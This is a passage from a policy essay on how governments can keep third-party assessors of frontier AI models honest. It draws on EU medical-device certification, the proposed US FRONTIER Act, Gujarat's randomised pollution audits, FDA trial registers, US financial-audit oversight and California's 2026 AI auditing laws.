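PIP deceived its assessor, so the case doesn't prove that it had shopped for a lenient one. In 2012 undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* tested more directly whether a manufacturer could find one. They approached notified bodies with an invented hip implant, modelled on one that its maker had withdrawn as unsafe, and found a Czech body willing to approve it. A certificate from that body would have opened the whole European market, so a manufacturer needed only one willing body. One investigation isn't enough to establish how common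 such leniency was.

The United States did not accept European certificates. In 2000 FDA inspectors visited PIP's factory and reported at least 11 failures in how the company made implants filled with salt water. PIP stopped selling those implants in the United States but kept selling implants in Europe for another ten years. The FDA's findings did not concern the industrial silicone, so they alone wouldn't have revealed the later fraud. But they could have given European officials a reason to look harder at the company, so a second authority helps much more if its findings reach the first.

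The EU tightened the system in 2017 with the Medical Device Regulation. A national authority still designates notified bodies, but experts from the European Commission and other member states now join it in assessing each candidate. Notified bodies must also make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. The joint assessments address the problem of the weakest national authorities, and the unannounced visits address the advance notice that had helped PIP hide its silicone.

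Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s, but only 20 held a designation under the EU's new medical device regulation when it took full effect in May 2021. The number rose to about 50 by 2025. Two other changes also contributed to the decline: the EU began inspecting notified bodies more strictly in 2013, and British bodies lost their status after Brexit.

By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates, about one for every four applications. In a survey that year, MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, found that certification took 13 to 18 months on average. The association wanted lighter rules, and some manufacturers had applied late or sent incomplete files, but the shortage was serious enough that the EU extended its deadline. Many older devices that were due to lose their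 certificates in May 2024 can now stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028 if their makers meet certain conditions.

A similar shortage could arise in AI. If governments agreed on strict common requirements and only two of today's few dozen assessors met them, those two might control when every new model could reach the market. Governments could partly prevent this by approving enough assessors before making certification compulsory. But the queue in Europe doesn't prove that the stricter rules were a mistake, because the alternative was to keep accepting certificates from bodies that might not have deserved trust.

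### Washington and the states

The United States has a similar problem with its own states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California's law inspired the other two, so the three overlap more than they conflict.

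The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this with one federal system. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size:

| Developer | Size, over the previous three years | Main additional duty |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on the risks of each new model |
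| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework and have an outsider audit compliance every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new official in the Commerce Department license the IVOs. Each applicant would propose its own tests and methods, and would get a licence only if the official found them adequate. The official would have to revoke the licence if a model that the IVO verified failed to meet the required level of safety. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. IVOs would therefore have a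 good reason to document the problems they find.

But the bill's safety standard is hard to apply. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Two honest IVOs could agree on the chance of a disaster and still disagree about the benefits, which might include future medical discoveries.

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, even if the Secretary refused to act.

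Section 9 would address overlap by barring states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

States would still have a part in enforcement. A state's attorney general could opt in to receive reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Having many enforcers for a single set of rules offers some protection if the federal government loses interest. But a state couldn't demand a better test if the federal standard became outdated.

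Technology companies argue for a single rulebook on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, most of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and states enacted 131 of those in 2025. Because the FRONTIER Act targets only a handful of frontier safety laws, the estimate is weak evidence about the value of Section 9.

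Opponents fear that Congress would freeze the rules while the technology changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate at which Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised the three-year ban on state rules in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thinks its sweeping limits on states would make it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act's limits are narrower, though the summary mentions no end date for them.

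Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Instead, Trahan published an outline of a different version on 19 November. Under her "floor preemption", federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. Federal officials could also order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

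At the start of December, Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that she may go ahead without him. The original bill is pending in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a new bill would still need the president's signature, and the administration asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

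A federal minimum would preserve the states as a check on the federal government, but it would also keep some of the overlap that Section 9 was meant to remove. It would also lead to disputes about which law is stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If a state required two audits a year but let developers hire unlicensed auditors, while federal law required one audit by a licensed IVO, a developer could plausibly argue that the state's law was weaker, and the state could argue that it was stronger.

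## Several assessors under one authority

Even if Congress and the states settle whose law applies, developers could still be free to hire the most lenient assessor the law allows. A government can prevent this by putting several assessors under a single authority. The authority could decide who may assess, which assessor goes to which developer and how much the work pays. It could also keep every report in one register and send a second team to repeat some of the tests (a back-check).

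| What the authority does | Problem it addresses | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses assessors | Incompetent or compromised assessors | Strict requirements keep newcomers out, and developers can still pick the most lenient licensee |
| Assigns an assessor to each developer | Assessor shopping | Assessors no longer gain clients by doing better work |
| Pays a fixed fee from a common fund | A developer's threat to withhold payment | An assessor earns the same fee for careless work |
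| Back-checks some assessments | Careless or false reports | Experts spend time on models that someone has already tested |
| Keeps a register of results | Reports that the developer would rather hide | One break-in could expose every developer's secrets |

The measures work better together than alone. Assignment and a fixed fee remove an assessor's reason to please the developer but also weaken its reason to work hard. An assessor that will get $2 million and another assignment next year whatever it reports can save money by testing less, though back-checks make that risky.

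### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence for such a package comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since a court ruling in 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor.

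Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for two years, 2009 and 2010. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, they picked 233 at random for a new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

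- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back to some plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

The researchers also took their own measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' honesty. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, so the auditors may have chosen numbers that would let the plants pass.

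Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were also more truthful at the plants in the new one. The terms of their work seem to have mattered more than their character, as with the New York inspectors whose pass rates changed when they moved to another garage.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those of the other plants, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the heaviest polluters. They were most at risk from an honest report, because the regulator could close a plant and mostly kept such penalties for extreme cases. More honest reports might have changed very little if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

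### Which part did the work?

Because the researchers chose the plants for the new system at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the system as a whole made auditors more honest. But it can't show which part was responsible, because every plant in the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together. The back-checks alone might have been enough, or they might have failed if the plants had still chosen their auditors.

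Accuracy pay started a year after the other measures, but comparing the two years gives only weak evidence of its effect, because by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real. To separate the effects of the first three measures, the researchers would have needed eight groups of about 59 plants, one for each combination. Frontier AI has fewer than eight leading developers, so nobody could run that experiment on it.

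A government that adopts only one of the measures can't count on getting the full effect. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment a general rule in 2015, but the experiment had tested it only in combination with the other measures.

Pollution is also much easier to check than an AI model. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading in a day and compare it with the legal limit. Repeating an AI assessment can take weeks, and two careful teams may disagree about what they saw, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. The researchers also ran much of the new system themselves, and busy officials might run it less carefully.

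### How often to repeat the tests

Suppose an assessor saves $400,000 by doing careless work on a model, and losing its licence would cost it $5 million in future profits. If repeating an assessment has a 60 percent chance of exposing careless work, the authority must repeat at least 13.3 percent of assessments to make carelessness unprofitable (0.4 ÷ (0.6 × 5)). If six developers each release four models a year, the authority would have to repeat four of the 24 assessments. If the only penalty were returning a $1 million fee, it would have to repeat 16.

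Back-checks are less effective when models are safe. If a model has no dangerous flaw, careful and careless assessors both report finding nothing, and a second team that also finds nothing can't tell them apart. If only one model in five has a flaw to miss, the chance of exposing careless work falls from 60 to 12 percent. The authority would then have to repeat two thirds of the assessments even if it could revoke licences. It could avoid much of this work by planting flaws in test models or by reading the first team's records to see how much that team had tested.

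Random checks can also miss the worst offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports a later experiment in Gujarat that more than doubled the chance that the regulator inspected a plant. Inspectors cited more plants for violations but found no more of the extreme polluters, and average emissions did not fall significantly. The extra inspections were mostly random, whereas the regulator normally used what it knew to target the worst plants. An AI authority should probably combine random back-checks, to keep every assessor alert, with targeted ones that follow up on complaints or on results that look too good.

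All back-checks need the developer's cooperation. The second team has to test the same version of the model with the same safeguards, so the developer must keep a copy and give the second team the same access as the first.

### A register that developers cannot edit

Drug regulation shows how much a register can reveal. Companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration about their trials in advance and later submit the results, including the disappointing ones. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them.

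| The agency's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the agency's files showed that 51 percent had. The agency knew about every trial because companies had to tell it about each one before they knew the result. A register of AI assessments would need the same rule. The developer would enter each assessment before it began, and the assessor would file the report directly with the authority.

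A developer might respond by commissioning fewer early tests, since each one could leave an embarrassing record. It might also call an assessment "consulting" to keep it off the register. The authority could exempt tests by the developer's own staff, but it would need a firm definition of an outside assessment.

A register containing only summaries would still spare governments from dealing with each assessor separately, but it would be much less useful for finding hidden results.

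### The American way of auditing companies

In American financial auditing, many assessors have worked under one authority since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers audit firms, sets their standards and inspects samples of their work. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit nearly all the largest listed companies.

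The board's inspectors found that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39 percent in 2024, and at the four largest firms it fell from 26 to 20 percent. These rates overstate the problem, because the board picks many risky audits to review, and poor evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, investors could not have discovered most of these failings from the auditors' reports.

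There is some evidence that the inspections improve audits. Many companies listed in the United States have foreign auditors, and for years some governments let the board inspect those auditors while others, including China's, refused. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in 2016. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a company's controls and to warn that a company might not survive. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but it agrees with the results from Gujarat.

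Unlike the Gujarat system, the American one lets each company choose and pay its auditor, though a committee of directors, not the executives, must do the hiring. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board considered making companies change their audit firm every few years. The House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid this, and the board dropped the idea. Assigning auditors to companies would restrict them more than compulsory rotation, so a government that proposed it for AI should expect strong opposition.

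### Who pays into the pool

Listed companies pay a levy based mainly on their market value, but the money funds the oversight board, not the audits. In Gujarat, the common fund paid the auditors. Pooled payment for AI would follow the Gujarat model. Anthropic favours pooled payment, as does the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit.

Someone has to decide how to divide the cost of assessments among developers. If assessing six developers costs $60 million a year and they split it equally, each pays $10 million. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion and 2 percent for one with $500 million. An equal levy would suit the largest companies and could discourage new ones. A levy proportional to revenue would be fairer, though a small company with a dangerous model might then pay much less than its assessment costs.

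Someone also has to set the assessors' fee. Under Gujarat's old system, plants often paid auditors less than proper measurements would have cost, which suggests that many were buying a report without a real inspection. A fixed fee can prevent this, but if the authority sets it too low, good assessors will stay away.

Even with pooled payment, developers could still reward or punish assessors in other ways, such as by granting or withholding access. Developers could also lobby together for a smaller levy, so the pool would be safer if the law fixed the levy for several years at a time.

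### How California's law became voluntary

California's legislature has twice considered requiring outside audits of frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The second, SB 53, at one point included annual audits from 2030. The California State Assembly (2025), analyzing that version, said the long delay would give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The legislature then removed the audits from the bill, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

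The 2025 draft of SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, instead offered developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm from AI systems that a state-approved private body had certified. Like Ball's similar proposal, this would have given developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

A later draft would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a stricter one for best practice. The California State Assembly described the IVOs in this version as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*, the commission could have designated "one or more" IVOs, so the state could have ended up with only one.

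Newsom signed the final version of SB 813, which left out the immunity and the commission, on 9 September 2026. Under the law, an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, designates IVOs. Applicants must show their expertise and submit the tests they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

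Developers don't have to hire an IVO. Those that do may pay it "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out paying directly for a favorable result, but the developer still chooses which IVO to hire and whether to hire it again. A market rate is also hard to determine when there are only about six large buyers.

A single sentence about evidence has replaced immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can no longer use a clean audit to stop the lawsuit, but may hope it will impress a jury.

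The act is also meant to limit repeated work. Where practicable, the agency should accept audits that developers or auditors prepared for substantially similar rules elsewhere, if the audits meet California's requirements. This could save a lot of work if several states adopt similar laws. But the agency could also accept a weak audit from another state unless it looks closely at how the auditor worked.

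### A register of auditors, not of findings

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Once it takes effect, auditors must register before selling or carrying out audits of compliance with state law. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not retaliate against their own whistleblowers.

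Lawmakers relaxed the rules on auditors working for the companies they audit before passing the bill. Earlier drafts would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company they had audited, and would have barred them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company only during the audit. It adds a general ban on relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence, which might cover a recent job but is more open to dispute.

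Licensed accountants can also avoid some of the independence and reporting rules if they meet certain conditions. The state's accountancy board would then investigate complaints against them. This spares accountants a second set of rules, but it gives California two authorities for the same kind of work. Large accounting firms may also find it easier to enter the market than small specialist evaluators do.

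| | Gujarat's new system | American financial auditing | California's two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may assess | Auditors the regulator approves | Firms the board registers | Auditors the state registers, some of them designated as IVOs |
| Who chooses | Chance | The company's directors | The developer |
| Who pays | A common fund | The company | The developer |
| Who checks the work | Engineers who repeat measurements | The board's inspectors | The state, if it investigates a complaint |
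| Who gets the report | The regulator | The public gets the opinion and inspectors can see the working papers | The developer |

California has centralised licensing but little else. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) must send the state and the legislature an annual report on their methods, governance and funding, but the report doesn't have to include what they found at each developer. A developer could therefore commission three audits and show officials only the best one.

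On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to carry them out sooner. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028, and to set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027 instead of the start of 2029. Newsom also asked for advice on making outside assessment compulsory.

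### The proposal of November 2026

The advice came in an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency dated 16 November and the governor released two days later. Its main recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would change California's system a great deal. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

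IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and assess developers continuously, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. This would close the largest gap in the 2026 laws, because a developer could no longer decide which findings the state sees.

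The report also answers the question of who sets the standard. In his order, Newsom had asked about verifying developers' safety documents against standards that an IVO judged adequate. An IVO could then have attracted clients by accepting an easy standard. If the state sets the baseline, IVOs have less room to compete this way, though a vague baseline would leave them some.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. The report recommends only that California *consider* having officials assign the assessors. One of its four expert advisers was Gillian Hadfield, whose own scheme lets developers choose among licensed regulators. Her involvement suggests that supporters of a market for assessors see assignment as at least worth discussing,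 though it doesn't mean that she has changed her mind.

The report is not law. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. By the start of December, four lawmakers had drafted bills. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, had proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Newsom planned another executive order for the week of 7 December, when the new legislature was due to take office, so that agencies could prepare for laws that had not yet passed.

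Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call a special session, in which new laws could take effect immediately. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) quotes Becerra's promise to put "independent verification" into law, along with shutdown powers and fuller incident reporting. He called the report a starting point, so he may not adopt all of it. A federal law like the original FRONTIER Act could also override a California mandate.

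Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, while California has decided more about who may audit. A developer that needs an audit for Illinois could look for an auditor on California's register, and California might accept the result. But annual audits are slow for this industry. A developer that releases a model every three months could release three between audits, which is a good reason for the continuous assessment that the Californian report recommends.

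### Are there enough assessors to assign?

If only a few organisations can do the work, an authority that assigns assessors may have nobody to choose from. A rough calculation suggests that the problem is serious but manageable. Suppose again that six developers release 24 models a year between them, and that assessing one model for one kind of danger takes 20 business days. Assessing all 24 would take a team 480 days. A team that works 230 days a year can complete 11 assessments, so three teams could cover one kind of danger and 12 could cover four.

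Embedded work takes longer. Apollo's team of six will spend four months on one question at OpenAI. Studying the same question at six developers every year would occupy two such teams full-time. A field of a few dozen organisations might manage all this, though many of them are small.

A proper lottery would be harder to arrange, because conflicts of interest could leave too few assessors to choose from. Suppose four licensed assessors can test models for biological weapons risks, but one has just worked for the developer and the leader of another owns shares in the developer. Only two are left, so the developer can guess which one will be assigned. Strict independence rules shrink the pool further. The authority would have to relax them for some roles or pay for new teams before it made assignment compulsory.

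Frequent changes of assessor would also waste time. If a team needs three months to learn how a developer works, it loses a quarter of a one-year assignment but only a twelfth of a three-year one. But longer assignments give assessors more time to become friends with the developer's staff. American law requires the lead partner on a financial audit to step down after five years but lets the firm stay. AI assessments could use a shorter limit and replace half the team at a time.

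### Keeping a reward for good work

Gujarat's second year shows one way to answer Scholl's objection that random assignment removes the reward for better work. Auditors there couldn't compete for plants but could earn more by being accurate. An AI authority could pay a basic fee and add a bonus for finding planted flaws. It would also have to deduct money for false alarms, or assessors would gain by reporting everything that looked slightly odd.

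An assessor might develop a method for finding flaws that officials don't know how to plant. It might earn nothing extra for this, and because the authority assigns assessors to developers, it couldn't look for a developer willing to try the method. The authority could reserve some assignments, perhaps one in ten, for new methods and have an established assessor test the same models. This would cost more, but it would show whether the new method worked. Officials would still choose which methods to try, and they might reject one that would have found backers in a market.

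Assignment also weakens price competition, but this matters less for frontier models than for most products. If a year's assessments of six developers cost $60 million, a 20 percent reduction would save $12 million, a small sum for companies that raise tens of billions.

### Who watches the authority?

An authority that licenses, assigns, pays and checks every assessor is a more valuable target than any single assessor, and its back-checks lose most of their value if assessors know where to expect them. The American audit board had this problem between 2015 and 2017. KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired staff from the board and used confidential information about which of its audits the board was about to inspect, so it could review the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors came. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty.

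Dividing the work between separate bodies can limit the damage if one of them is improperly influenced. In Gujarat, colleges carried out the back-checks while the regulator decided on penalties. An AI authority could license and assign assessors while a safety institute repeated their tests, so a developer would have to influence both. California's act, by contrast, requires the working groups that advise on criteria for IVOs to include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know things that officials don't, and rivals may keep each other honest, but they share an interest in criteria that are easy to satisfy.

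Politicians may want influence too. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the audit board, removed the board's chair in 2021 and asked another to resign in 2025, each time after a new president took office. California could see similar pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* reports that the governor, a likely presidential candidate in 2028, presented the November report in Washington while the public worried about cyberattacks. The same week, the state's attorney general announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

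If state officials then picked OpenAI's assessor, the company could reasonably ask whether they wanted a fair report or evidence for the lawsuit. A lottery would remove much of the reason for that complaint, because no official would choose the assessor. The authority would still decide who qualifies for the draw, so before each one it would have to publish the list of names and its reasons for leaving anyone out.
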